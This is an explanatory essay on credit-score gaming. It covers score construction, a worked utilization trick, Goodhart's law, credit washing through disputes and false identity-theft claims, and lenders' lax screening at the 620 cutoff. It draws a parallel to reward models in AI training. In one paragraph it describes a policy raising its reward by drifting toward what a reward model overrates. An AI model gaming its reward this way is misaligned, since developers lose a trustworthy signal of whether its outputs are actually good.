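# Credit score gaming and what it teaches about reward models under optimization

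## What a credit score measures and how a proxy can be gamed

A credit score is a number that ranks people by how likely they are to repay what they borrow. In the United States most scores run from 300 to 850, and a higher score means lower risk. Lenders use scores to decide whether to grant a card, a car loan or a mortgage, and at what interest rate. A statistical model calculates the score from a person's credit file, a record of past borrowing and repayment. Lenders can't know in advance whether an applicant will repay, so they use the score as a proxy. Borrowers, lenders and paid advisers can all alter what goes into the file, and some have found ways to change the score without changing the borrower's risk. Developers of AI systems now face a similar problem when they train one model to maximize a score that another model produces.

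### From a repayment to a number

The data behind a credit score comes mostly from lenders. Each month, tens of thousands of firms send updates on their customers' accounts to three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, whose files cover about nine in ten American adults, according to *Consumer Credit Reporting Data* (Gibbs, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, 2023). With a few exceptions, such as federal student loans, the law doesn't require lenders to report. One reason they do is that some bureaus share data only with firms that supply it.

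A credit file holds one entry per account, called a tradeline, which records the date the account opened, its limit or original amount, the latest balance, and a month-by-month payment history. Most of the rest of the file consists of debts in collection, bankruptcies and a log of inquiries (requests to see the file). Files do not normally contain income, savings or household spending, and payday lenders mostly do not report. The balance is the last one the lender sent, for a single day that may be weeks in the past.

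A bureau calculates a credit score when a lender asks for one, rather than storing it in the file. It does this by applying a scorer's formula to the file as it stands at that moment. A *scorer* is whoever builds and maintains the score. The best known is FICO, formerly Fair Isaac, and its main rival is VantageScore, a company that the three bureaus set up together in 2006. Landlords, insurers, phone companies and some employers also look at credit information, so a better record can help with more than borrowing. This describes the United States. Some countries run state registers that lenders must join, and some bureaus elsewhere record only missed payments, so a loophole in the American system may not exist in other countries.

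Both commercial families of scores start from a prediction: the chance that a person will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within the next 24 months. If *p* is the estimated chance of avoiding that, the score is

score = *a* + *b* × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

where *a* and *b* are constants that give a convenient range. On such a scale a fixed number of points always multiplies the odds by the same factor, which means that the same drop matters much more at the bottom. Suppose 100 points stood for a fivefold change in the odds. A borrower with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of repaying would go from a 1 percent to a 5 percent chance of default; a borrower with odds of 4 to 1 would go from 20 percent to 56 percent. Those numbers are made up, but the real spread is wide too. Fair Isaac's figures in the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) put the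 share of new accounts that went bad at about 40 percent for people scoring below 520 and under 1 percent for people at 760 or above.

### The Federal Reserve's open model

The commercial formulas are secret, and researchers who buy bureau data generally sign contracts that forbid them to reverse-engineer the scores. But for the 2007 report, the Federal Reserve's staff built their own scoring model, the "FRB base model", and published its points. Congress had asked for a study of how credit scoring affects access to loans.

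The staff began with a random sample of 301,536 people's TransUnion files as of 30 June 2003 and obtained updated files for the end of 2004. They judged outcomes over the eighteen months in between. A person counted as "bad" if any account fell 90 days or more behind or ended in bankruptcy, repossession, collection or charge-off (debt the lender wrote off as a loss). A new collection entry or public record, such as a court judgment, also made a person "bad". A person counted as "good" if every account stayed in order, apart from at most one slip of up to 30 days. The staff excluded from the fitting everyone in between and anyone whose file was too sparse to score. That left 200,437 people, of whom 28.0 percent were bad.

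The staff then split these people into three groups and built a separate table of points, or scorecard, for each. In *Credit Where None is Due?*, Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010) call the groups "thin", "dirty" and "clean".

| Scorecard | Who belongs on it | Share of people | Went bad within 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | Two or fewer accounts | 9.9% | 34.8% |
| Dirty | Three or more accounts, with a serious delinquency, a collection or a public record such as a bankruptcy | 31.2% | 64.7% |
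| Clean | Three or more accounts, with none of those | 58.9% | 7.4% |

Each group had 312 candidate characteristics, which are ready-made summaries that TransUnion offers to model builders. The Federal Reserve's list includes the number of open mortgages and the months since the last inquiry. A program divided each characteristic into ranges. It kept a cut only if people on either side repaid at significantly different rates and if risk only rose or only fell across the whole characteristic. It then added characteristics one at a time, starting with the most predictive, and stopped when another one improved the separation of goods from bads by less than 0.75 percent. The final scorecards used 19 of the 312 characteristics, with eight to ten on each scorecard.

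The weights came from a regression that coded a good outcome as 1,000 and a bad one as 0, so a person's raw score is 1,000 times their estimated chance of a good outcome. The staff then converted raw scores to percentile ranks from 0 to 100. One step on that scale equals roughly five FICO points.

The Federal Reserve's tables show how many points a borrower could gain or lose on each part of a credit score. On the clean scorecard, borrowers who use no more than 6.7 percent of their revolving credit lose nothing. The loss is only 5 raw points at 26 percent, 45 at 60 percent, and 172 from 91.7 percent upward. Average account age earns nothing up to nine months and 123 points at three years, but decades more add only 46. This helps explain why a newcomer might pay to be added to a stranger's old card, which Avery and colleagues simulated with this model. Late payments matter most. A borrower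 with no delinquency on file gets 485 points, while one who is late this month gets none, though 310 of those points come back within five months.

The model is a simplified version of a commercial credit score. FICO's standard score had ten scorecards at the time, companies that build commercial scores usually track people for 24 months, and the model's exact point values are specific to 2003 and 2004. Still, industry representatives told the Federal Reserve that the model predicted about as well as other general-purpose scores.

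### One borrower, two ways to 790

A smaller, invented scorecard of the same form is easier to work by hand. Each borrower starts with 650 points, and the total is how many out of 1,000 people with a similar credit file would stay in good standing.

| Characteristic | Range | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization (reported card balance divided by the card's limit) | Under 10% | 0 |
| | 10% to under 50% | −30 |
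| | 50% to under 90% | −80 |
| | 90% or more | −150 |
| Average account age | Under 2 years | 0 |
| | 2 to under 6 years | +60 |
| | 6 years or more | +100 |
| Late payments in the past two years | None | +200 |
| | One | +80 |
| | Two or more | 0 |

Dana owes $4,600 on a card with a $5,000 limit, a utilization of 92 percent. Her accounts are three years old on average, and she paid one bill late five months ago. Her score is 650 − 150 + 60 + 80 = 640, so a lender with a minimum of 700 turns her down.

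Dana learns that her card company reports balances on the 28th of the month. On the 26th she borrows $4,200 from her brother and pays the card down to $400. The company reports a utilization of 8 percent, the 150-point deduction disappears, and her score is 790. A week later she borrows $4,200 on the card to repay her brother. Apart from fees and interest, her total debt stays at $4,600 throughout.

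Suppose instead that she takes extra shifts and pays her balance down by $420 a month for ten months, to $400. Her accounts are a little older but still in the same range, and the late payment still counts. Her score is again 790, and nothing on the scorecard distinguishes it from the other 790, even though this time she actually owes less and has $4,600 of unused credit to fall back on in a bad month.

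The *target* is what the scorer wants to know or obtain, in this case whether Dana will repay. The *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for the target, here her score. *Gaming* means changing the score without changing the target, and *improvement* means changing the score by changing the target. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses "gaming" more narrowly, for methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules. The wider sense fits the history of credit scores better because that history includes false claims and invented people.

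Gaming the score costs the lender money. If a thousand borrowers copied Dana's arrangement with her brother, a lender who trusted the 790 would expect 210 of them to go bad, but about 360 would.

Whether a borrower has really improved is less clear than it looks, because a scorecard awards points based on correlations. People with low balances repay more often, but part of the reason may be that careful people keep low balances. If that were the whole reason, Dana's ten months of extra shifts to pay down her card would have raised her score by making her file resemble a careful person's, without making her any more likely to repay. Many real efforts to raise a score probably fall somewhere between this case and genuine improvement.

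*Optimization pressure*, meaning how hard and with how many attempts someone searches for a higher score, also matters. A firm that sells Dana's trick to ten thousand customers and records what worked applies far more pressure than Dana did by trying it once. The firm can also justify looking for weaknesses too obscure to be worth any single borrower's effort.

### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, described the general problem, now called Goodhart's law, in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. He observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities try to use it for control. Central bankers had seen a fairly steady relation between the money supply and the rest of the economy, but it broke down when they began using it to guide policy.

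Hardt and colleagues put the law in a form closer to credit scoring: "If a measure becomes the public's goal, it is no longer a good measure." (The most familiar version has "target" instead of "goal", meaning the thing people aim at, which is called the proxy above.) In their example, a school learns that pupils from homes with many books do well and starts to admit pupils on that basis. Books are cheap, so parents fill the attic with ones that nobody reads. In a remark that Gibbs and colleagues quote, Mark Zandi, an economist at Moody's, suggests that credit scores may no longer mean what they used to because people work so hard to raise them.

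Taken literally, Goodhart's law is too strong, because a measure can get somewhat worse and still be useful. We would expect this if gaming the measure takes a lot of money or effort, or if only a few people do it. How much predictive power a score has lost is an empirical question, and answering it requires a way to measure that power.

### Two measures of predictive power

Credit analysts rely mainly on two such measures, which we can illustrate with nine invented borrowers. Four of them, with scores of 500, 560, 640 and 720, later default. The other five, with scores of 600, 690, 760, 800 and 850, repay. Dana is the defaulter with a score of 640.

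The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic measures how well a single cutoff can divide the two groups. It is the largest gap, across all cutoffs, between the percentage of defaulters who score at or below the cutoff and the percentage of repayers who do. It ranges from 0 for a useless score to 100 for a perfect one. At a cutoff of 720, all four defaulters and two of the five repayers score at or below the cutoff, so the gap is 100 − 40 = 60. No other cutoff produces a larger gap, so KS is 60.

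AUC, short for "area under the curve", uses the whole ranking. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen repayer has a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter, with ties counting half. Random scores would give 50 percent on average. Here, the repayer has the higher score in 17 of the 5 × 4 = 20 pairs, so AUC is 85 percent.

Dana's two routes to 790 push these numbers in opposite directions.

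| What Dana does | KS | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves her score at 640, then defaults | 60 | 85% |
| Games her score to 790, then defaults | 50 | 75% |
| Improves to 790, then repays | 67 | 89% |

In real data, a recession, a change in who applies for credit or a badly fitted model can also lower KS or AUC, so a fall does not by itself establish gaming. Comparing values across studies also requires checking which people and which outcome each study used. The FRB base model has a KS of 73.0 for the whole scorable population but only 53.4 within the clean scorecard, where the easy distinctions have already been made. When Avery and colleagues tested the same model only on newly opened accounts, they got 57.1. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, report an AUC of about 85 percent for a widely used commercial score and about 91 percent for their own machine-learning model, both on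 Experian files from 2004 to 2015. Outside estimates like theirs are valuable because no law requires scorers to publish their own.

### The counterpart in AI training

Judging an AI system's answers one by one is slow and expensive. Many AI developers therefore train a *reward model*, a model that predicts how good an AI system's output is, and use its score in training. The reward model often learns from examples that people have compared. Its score is a proxy, as Dana's 640 was. An *evaluator* is any person, program or model that grades an AI system's output or behaviour, whether or not the grade is used in training. The *policy* is the AI system that developers train or select to score well. Its score can rise because its answers improve or because they drift toward whatever the reward model overrates, and it can make thousands of attempts before a card company next reports a balance.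 Credit scoring is a useful comparison because people have exploited scores for decades, many of the exploits and the scorers' responses are public, and defaults are observable. A lender who approves Dana because of her 790 will know within a couple of years whether she paid, but a developer may never get such a clear check on whether a highly scored answer was good.

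## Disputing accurate records, from the 1970 credit reporting law to AI-written complaints

Dana raised her score by moving money around for a few days. She could also have disputed the one late payment in her file, which federal law lets her do for free. Congress created that right so that people could get false records corrected, but borrowers and the firms they hire have also used it to get accurate negative records hidden from credit reports. Lenders call this *credit washing*, and it often involves a false claim of identity theft.

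### The right to dispute

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, the main American law on credit files, lets people dispute any item they believe is inaccurate or incomplete. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees the credit bureaus, tells people in *How do I dispute an error on my credit report?* to contact both the credit bureau and the company that supplied the item. The credit bureau generally has 30 days to investigate and another 15 to review new evidence, as National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes* explains. The original act required only an answer within a reasonable time. Congress added the 30-day deadline in 1996.

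In practice, credit bureaus investigate disputes mostly by asking the lender. According to *What States Can Do to Stop Credit Reporting Abuses*, by the National Consumer Law Center, a nonprofit that works for low-income borrowers, the bureau uploads the dispute, sends the lender or debt collector a code of two or three digits, and accepts whatever answer comes back. If the lender confirms the item, it stays on the report, but the law requires the bureau to remove an item it can't verify, perhaps because the lender never replied.

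That rule puts the burden of proof on the companies that hold the records. Without it, people would have to prove that a loan never existed, and a false debt could stay on their file for years because the collector that reported it had closed down.

When a thief borrows in someone else's name, the lender has a real loan recorded under the victim's name, so it may well confirm the debt when the victim disputes it. In 2003 Congress gave identity-theft victims a separate right to *block* such records. The victim sends the bureau proof of identity, an identity-theft report and a statement that the account isn't theirs, and the bureau must hide the account within four business days. The report can come from the police or from a form on the Federal Trade Commission's website, and lying on it is a crime. A bureau may refuse or lift a block if it finds that the claim was false.

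The 2003 law also lets people pursue disputes through the government. According to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), federal agencies must pass on complaints from people who say they have already disputed an error, and the credit bureau must review each one. The CFPB passes complaints on through an online portal, and companies have 15 days to answer, or up to 60 if they need longer.

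### From correction to credit washing

Suppose Dana's late payment is real and she disputes it anyway. Her card company will probably confirm it. But the company may have sold the account, lost the old statements when it changed computer systems, or decided that one late payment isn't worth a clerk's time. If it doesn't answer by the deadline, the late payment comes off her credit report. On the invented scorecard, a borrower with no late payments gets 200 points instead of 80, so Dana's score rises from 640 to 760 and passes the lender's minimum of 700, although she is no more likely to repay.

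Now suppose that Dana paid on time and the card company recorded the payment as late by mistake. The same letter raises her score to the same 760, which is now the right number. Like gaming, a correction changes the score without changing the target, but it makes the score a more accurate proxy, while credit washing makes it a less accurate one. A bureau can tell them apart only by finding out whether the record was true.

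Dana loses almost nothing if a dispute fails, so she can try again with different wording. The law lets bureaus dismiss frivolous disputes, but only if they recognize them. A firm with thousands of customers can also learn which lenders tend to miss the deadline. National Mortgage News' *CFPB accused of siding with credit bureaus on complaints* describes credit washing as exploiting the temporary removal of an item during the investigation. The bureau can restore the item if the lender later verifies it, but by then the borrower may already have a new loan.

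The identity-theft block works faster. Someone who took out a car loan and stopped paying can tell the bureau that a thief took out the loan, and the bureau removes the account from the credit report within days. The lender can object only afterwards, even if it holds a signed contract. Since 2022, survivors of human trafficking have had a similar right to hide debts that resulted from it, and TransUnion's *What is credit washing?* describes people using fraudulent documents to claim that protection. The company counted about 92 times as many such suppressions in December 2024 as a year earlier, though the starting number was probably small because the right was still new.

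The CFPB expected the bureaus to treat complaints about errors submitted through its portal as disputes, so a borrower whose letter had failed could get a second investigation, this time with a regulator watching. One online submission can produce complaints about as many as four companies.

### Credit repair and the 1996 act

Credit-repair firms write disputes for a fee. Much of this work is legal, and customers could do it themselves for free. Congress regulated the firms through the Credit Repair Organizations Act of 1996, which it passed in the same package as the 30-day deadline. Firms may not make misleading statements to a bureau or lender, advise customers to make them, or take payment before finishing the work. They must give customers a written contract, three days to cancel, and a notice that nobody has a right to have accurate, current and verifiable information removed.

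The 1996 act is easier to enforce against early fees than against dispute letters. A firm that bills too early leaves billing records, but a letter asking a bureau to verify an account can be free of false statements, and it is hard to prove that the firm knew the account was accurate. In 2023 the companies behind Lexington Law and CreditRepair.com, two of the largest credit repair brands, settled a CFPB lawsuit over early fees by accepting a judgment of about $2.7 billion. That case relied on a federal telemarketing rule rather than the 1996 act.

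The business has since moved online. Mullins (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, describes firms that charge a subscription and use bots and boilerplate to get accurate records erased. According to the Consumer Data Industry Association, the bureaus' trade group, credit-repair companies use social media to encourage disputes, including false claims of identity theft (Harris, *Inside CFPB complaint portal changes, AI-driven rise in credit washing*). The 1996 act covers people who take money or something else of value for credit repair, so someone who posts a free video on how to file a false claim may fall outside it.

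### What happened after the records disappeared

Bureaus normally keep the records they remove from credit reports. TransUnion says it never deletes credit data but *suppresses* it, hiding it from lenders while keeping it on file. TransUnion can then check how people with suppressed records went on to repay.

TransUnion analysed its American files in 2025 and reports that 31 percent of accounts opened after an identity-fraud suppression ended in an early charge-off, compared with 6 percent for people with no suppression. A companion page, *The Dirt on Credit Washing*, says that people with suppressed charge-offs were three and a half times as likely to default within a year of opening an account. It puts the average early loss at $22,000 on a car loan and $11,000 on a store card.

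TransUnion sells a product that detects credit washing, so it gains if lenders think the problem is large. The comparison between 31 and 6 percent also overstates the effect of hiding records. People without hidden records include millions who have never defaulted, and we would expect them to do better than people with a charge-off, hidden or not. A fairer comparison would be between people with the same score, with and without hidden records. In one such comparison, TransUnion found that people with hidden records who scored in its top band, "super prime", behaved like "near prime" borrowers, who normally have much lower scores. That is better evidence that the scores were wrong, though the company's summary gives no figure.

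The 31 percent could also understate the risk from false claims, because the group presumably includes real victims of identity theft. If half the accounts belonged to real victims who defaulted at the ordinary 6 percent rate, the other half would have to default at 56 percent to produce an average of 31.

Consumer-initiated suppressions of charged-off accounts rose 504 percent between January 2024 and August 2025. The American Financial Services Association, a lenders' trade group, argues in *Credit Reporting Under Attack* (2026) that credit washing contributes substantially to $10.2 billion of fraud losses in vehicle finance, but doesn't estimate its share.

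Yet lenders made 97 percent of all charge-off suppressions. They hid about 10 million charged-off accounts in the first half of 2025. If the 97 percent holds for those months, consumers' claims led to about 300,000 more. TransUnion says that lenders have legitimate business reasons, such as giving a borrower an incentive to settle a debt. It also says that these suppressions carry a risk similar to the fraud-related ones.

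A lender that has already written off a loan may collect a little more by offering to remove the negative entry from the borrower's credit report. It loses nothing if the borrower's score then misleads the next lender, which bears that risk. Some of these suppressions may have begun with a consumer's dispute, because TransUnion counts disputes that timed out as "account maintenance" by the lender. A borrower who disputed a true debt and got no reply within 30 days could therefore be counted in the 97 percent.

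### From 150,000 complaints to 5.8 million

The CFPB's complaint counts go back further than TransUnion's figures and come from an agency with no commercial interest in them. The 2019 count comes from the CFPB's statement on its complaint system, and the 2025 count from its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). The counts for the years between come from earlier CFPB reports, gathered for testimony to Congress in *Promoting Access to Credit for Everyday Americans* (Wu, 2026).

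| Year | Complaints about credit or consumer reporting |
|---|---|
| 2019 | More than 150,000 |
| 2022 | 978,000 |
| 2023 | 1.3 million |
| 2024 | 2.7 million |
| 2025 | 5.8 million |

These figures count complaints rather than people, since one person can complain about several companies and complain again later. About 5.1 million of the 2025 complaints concerned Equifax, Experian or TransUnion.

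The CFPB lists several overlapping causes. Credit-repair firms use the portal in their business, and influencers urge their followers to complain. New companies try to boost scores by disputing accurate information. People also use AI tools that can act on their behalf. In its annual report, the CFPB adds that more people are using the portal and more are returning to it, and argues that large language models and AI agents let bad actors flood it with duplicate and spurious complaints.

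The agency doesn't estimate how much of the growth each cause explains. AI can't have started the growth, because complaints had already increased more than sixfold by 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of that year. Complaints increased about sixfold again over the next three years. AI may have kept the growth going by making them easier to write. It can also reword each copy of a complaint, which makes form letters harder for a bureau to spot.

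The CFPB's tables show 462,641 credit-reporting complaints from Georgia in 2025 and 963 from Vermont, or about 4,300 and 150 per 100,000 residents. Errors in credit files are unlikely to be almost thirty times as common in Georgia. Organized filing could produce the gap, but so could differences in how many people have bad marks on their files and know about the portal.

### The consumer advocates' case

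Advocates for borrowers say that talk of gaming distracts from a system full of mistakes. Wu, who directs work on consumer reporting at the National Consumer Law Center, points to a 2012 Federal Trade Commission study, which found that one in five consumers had a verified error on a credit report and one in twenty had an error serious enough to get them refused or charged more. The second group would be more than 10 million people. Studies by the magazine *Consumer Reports* in 2021 and 2024 found similar shares.

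So there are enough serious errors to fill the portal with honest complaints. But if error rates have stayed about the same since 2012, errors alone can't explain why complaints rose almost fortyfold after 2019. The growth must come mainly from people complaining more often, either about errors or about accurate records.

The advocates also argue that the bureaus investigate badly. Wu describes David Anthony Taylor, a veteran who sold his house after a lender preapproved him for a new mortgage. According to his lawsuit, Equifax had mixed his file with David Allan Taylor's, even though the two men had different birth dates and Social Security numbers. He disputed the errors for six months without success, couldn't complete the purchase, and spent months in a motel. The National Consumer Law Center describes a Florida case in which the thief pleaded guilty to identity theft, but the bureau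 and the card company still refused to remove the debt. The court sided with them. The CFPB has made a similar accusation in its suit against Experian, which it continued even as it dropped other credit-reporting cases, according to Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026).

Advocates also doubt that credit-repair firms write most of the complaints. Wu cites the CFPB's annual report as saying that companies flagged only 10 percent as possibly coming from an unauthorized third party, but that figure covers every "administrative response", which also includes suspected fraud and pending lawsuits. Across all financial products, companies returned 63,200 complaints because of an unauthorized third party, about 1 percent of those they received. They returned another 469,800 for suspected fraud.

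Neither number is a good estimate of misuse, because a firm that writes in its customer's name, with the customer's own details, is hard to detect, and a company can call a complaint fraudulent when it isn't. According to the CFPB, a single national bureau made more than 90 percent of the fraud returns. The three bureaus probably receive similar complaints, so the gap suggests that they apply very different tests. Suspicion has hurt honest people before. Wu cites a jury verdict against Experian over its practice of treating disputes as "suspicious".

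### Two readings of 2.1 million complaints

The CFPB reports that the three bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints with "non-monetary relief" in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Relief usually means that the bureau changed or removed something in the file. The count includes both corrected errors and true debts removed because nobody verified them in time, so an advocate can read the total as evidence that the portal corrects the bureaus' errors, while a lender can read it as evidence that the portal rewards gaming.

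The count can't be used to decide between them, because a bureau can close a complaint without anyone establishing whether the original record was true. The bureaus also defined relief differently, as the CFPB found when it asked them.

Changes over time suggest that relief depends heavily on how the bureaus choose to respond. According to ProPublica, an investigative news organization, the rate at which consumers got relief rose under the Biden administration to about ten times its 2020 level. Wu, citing ProPublica's analysis, reports that after the Trump administration curtailed the CFPB's oversight, TransUnion's rate fell by half and Experian's fell from 20 percent to less than 1 percent. The share of complaints with merit is unlikely to have changed that much that quickly. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Duckworth, Kim, Blunt Rochester Press Credit Reporting Companies on Abandoning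 Consumers* quotes letters in which four senators told the bureaus that nearly every complaint about Experian in 2025 seemed to have ended without relief. If so, Equifax and TransUnion must have granted almost all of the 2.1 million.

If relief mostly fixed errors, the people who received it should go on to repay about as often as their new scores predict. If it mostly hid true debts, more of them should default than those scores predict. TransUnion's suppression figures suggest that relief mostly hid true debts for charged-off accounts. But lenders made nearly all of those suppressions, so the figures are weak evidence about the typical complaint. A bureau could help settle the question by running this test on complaints directly, since it holds both the hidden records and the later repayments.

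### Tighter rules for complaints in 2026

In January 2026 the Consumer Data Industry Association asked the CFPB to make complaints harder to automate. Its requests included two-factor authentication, a cap on complaints per phone number, and limits on complaints about different people from one internet address. The address limits could shut out people who complain from a library or a domestic violence shelter, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Moves to Protect Credit Reporting Companies*.

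The CFPB soon added three pages of notices to the portal, as National Mortgage News reported. They tell people to dispute an error with the credit bureau first and wait 45 days before complaining. People must also attest that their complaint is true and give enough personal information to identify themselves. PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* (2026) reports that the CFPB announced a broader overhaul on 24 June. Anyone who opens an online account must now verify an email address and a mobile phone, and third parties must disclose their role in a complaint. The CFPB also gave companies clearer definitions of relief and planned to check postal addresses.

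Identity checks make it harder to file a complaint in someone's name without their consent. They do much less to stop real borrowers from lying about real debts, because those borrowers can pass every check.

The rule about disputing first is hard to apply because someone has to determine whether a dispute took place. About 90 percent of people who complain about an error say that they already disputed it. The CFPB found that from January 2024 to June 2025, Equifax confirmed this for about 37 percent and TransUnion for about 30 percent, while Experian's figure was at least as high as the share consumers reported. If bureaus could return every complaint for which they had no earlier dispute on record, TransUnion could return about 70 percent of these complaints and Experian hardly any. The CFPB is considering a new response category for such returns. Wu notes that in 2022, under different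 leadership, the CFPB had concluded that the companies' word would be unreliable.

The *Eliminating Fraud in the CFPB’s Complaint Database Act* (2026), which members of the House introduced in February 2026, would go further. According to Wu, who opposes the bill, it would make people wait 60 days after a dispute and let companies close complaints they consider frivolous. She argues that two months is too long for someone about to close on a house or start a job.

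On 14 August the CFPB said it would stop publishing what people write in their complaints because it considers the accounts one-sided (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). It will also drop its data visualizations, and advocates warn that the public will find it harder to see patterns of misconduct (Law360, *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*). Outside researchers will also lose a way to look for form letters and AI-written text. The CFPB usually publishes its annual count in the spring, so the first full count under the new rules should come in 2027. Even a sharp fall in complaints would be hard to interpret, because the notices can discourage people with real errors as well as people with false claims.

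TransUnion has taken a different approach and built a score from the hidden records. Its Credit Washing Default Score predicts future charge-offs, and companion measures flag files in which charge-offs or inquiries have dropped unusually fast. TransUnion says the tools comply with the Fair Credit Reporting Act and are "not adverse actionable", which in the industry means a lender can't use them as grounds for refusing someone. But it suggests that lenders respond to signs of suppression with a lower initial credit limit or a manual review. Charge-offs also vanish suddenly from the files of real identity theft victims, so someone who used the block as Congress intended could end up with a smaller credit line.

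## Lenders and the 620 cutoff, from the 1990s to the mortgage crisis

Mortgage lenders in the early 2000s could exploit credit scores without changing anyone's credit file, unlike a lender that hides a charge-off in return for a settlement. They sold most of their riskier loans to investors, who saw each borrower's score and a few other figures. A lender could therefore approve people who looked good on those figures and ignore whatever else it knew or could have found out. Economists have argued since 2007 about how often lenders did this and how much it added to the mortgage defaults that set off the financial crisis.

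### What the buyer of a loan sees

A mortgage lender can keep a loan and collect the payments, or sell it. In *securitization*, a buyer pools thousands of loans and sells investors the right to the payments. The lender gets its money back at once and can lend it again, while investors spread their risk over many borrowers. The largest buyers are Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress set up to support the mortgage market, and their securities carry an explicit or implied government guarantee. Investment banks ran a "private-label" market without this guarantee, and bought many *subprime* loans for it, broadly those made to people with recent trouble in their credit files. According to *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009), the share of new subprime loans that were securitized rose from about 30 percent in 1997 to almost 85 percent in 2006.

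Economists distinguish *hard information*, which an outsider can verify, from *soft information*, which an outsider can't. Investors can put only hard information in a contract, such as a credit score or the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a percentage of the home's value). A loan officer's sense that an applicant is about to lose their job is soft, as is a suspicion that the appraiser has overvalued the house.

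Soft information matters most when hard information is sparse. On a "low-documentation" loan, the borrower gave no proof of income, and sometimes none of savings, so a buyer of the loan knew the borrower's credit score but had no evidence of what the borrower earned. These loans grew from about a quarter of securitized subprime loans in 1997 to 44 percent in 2006.

### One score, two default rates

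Suppose 1,000 people with a score of 640 apply for low-documentation loans. 800 of them state their incomes accurately, and 10 percent of that group would default. The other 200 exaggerate their incomes, and 40 percent of them would default. A careful lender calls every employer, turns down the 200, and makes 800 loans, of which 80 default. Anyone who studies those loans will conclude that a score of 640 means a 10 percent chance of default.

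Then the lender stops making the phone calls. It now makes 1,000 loans and 160 go bad, so the same score means a 16 percent chance of default. A model fitted to the earlier loans would predict only 100 defaults. The lender has changed which people with a score of 640 get a loan. Nobody's score has changed and nobody has become less likely to repay, so this isn't gaming in the way Dana's two-day repayment was.

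To see why a lender might stop, suppose the calls cost $1,000 per applicant, or $1 million in all. Each default costs whoever owns the loan $50,000, and each loan that is repaid earns its owner $5,000. If the lender keeps its loans, refusing the 200 exaggerators saves $4 million on the 80 who would default and forgoes $600,000 on the 120 who would repay. After paying for the calls, the lender is $2.4 million better off. But if it sells every loan at a profit of $3,000, refusing the 200 costs it $600,000 in lost sales, so the calls leave it $1.6 million worse off. For a lender that sells a random share *s* of its loans, the gain from checking, in millions of dollars, is

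2.4 × (1 − *s*) − 1.6 × *s* = 2.4 − 4*s*,

which turns negative once the lender sells more than 60 percent.

Rajan and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. In their model, lenders stop collecting soft information if they sell enough of their loans. Investors know that lenders have stopped checking, so they pay less for every loan with a middling score. But the lower price doesn't lead lenders to resume checking, because investors can't tell which lenders checked and so pay the same to all of them.

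Real buyers had some defences. They audited lenders, wrote detailed rules for approving loans, and could often return a loan that defaulted soon after the sale. Economists studied whether these defences were enough by looking at loans around a credit score of 620.

### Just above and just below 620

In the mid-1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac issued guidelines that treated a FICO score of 620 as a dividing line. Lenders could generally accept a borrower's credit above that score but were supposed to look more closely below it. In its guide, Freddie Mac called a score under 620 a strong sign of unacceptable credit. The rating agencies Fitch and Standard & Poor's also used the cutoff when estimating how many subprime loans would default. One lender announced on its website that it would give every application with a score below 620 a second review, whatever the application's other strengths.

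Borrowers with scores of 619 and 621 carry almost the same risk. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) therefore used the 620 cutoff as a natural experiment in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* If investors were more willing to buy loans made at 621, lenders would have less reason to investigate those applicants, even though they were otherwise much like applicants at 619.

Keys and colleagues studied more than a million subprime home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006. They counted the loans at each score, fitted a smooth curve on either side of 620, and measured the gap between the curves at the cutoff. They found that the number of low-documentation loans roughly doubled at 620. In their 2008 draft, the jump averages 110 percent and ranges by year from 73 to 193 percent. Interest rates, loan-to-value ratios and neighbourhood incomes hardly changed there.

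Borrowers just above 620 should have defaulted slightly less often than those just below, but they defaulted more. In the draft, the jump is about one percentage point, or about a fifth of the average two-year default rate of about 5 percent. Keys and colleagues give a range of half a point to one point in a summary of the version they were about to publish.

For loans with full documentation, the cutoff was 600, and lenders again securitized about twice as many loans just above it as just below. But default rates on the two sides didn't differ significantly. This fits the idea that soft information was responsible, because a lender who already has a borrower's tax returns and bank statements has less to learn from further checks.

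### Who was following the rule?

Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, first circulated in 2009, accept that defaults jumped at 620 but offer another explanation. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac wrote guidelines for the lenders that made the loans, and mortgage software spread the cutoff through the industry. A lender that followed the guidelines would examine an applicant with 619 more closely than one with 620, even if it planned to keep both loans. This is reasonable because a thorough review has a fixed cost and is more likely to be worth it when the applicant's score is low.

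On this account, lenders turned away more of the bad risks below 620, so the borrowers they accepted there were safer. This screening, rather than securitization, caused the jump in defaults. Bubb and Kaufman even count the jump as evidence that large buyers could control lenders, since so many lenders obeyed the guideline.

The two explanations predict different patterns in the share of loans that lenders sold. If investors' preferences caused the jump, lenders should have sold a larger share of their loans at 620 than at 619. Keys and colleagues couldn't check this in their main data, which contained only securitized loans. A doubling in the number of loans sold could mean that lenders sold a larger share, or that they made twice as many loans and sold the same share. Bubb and Kaufman used a database that also included loans the lenders kept. They found jumps in lending and defaults at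 620 and 660, but no jump in the share sold at either score.

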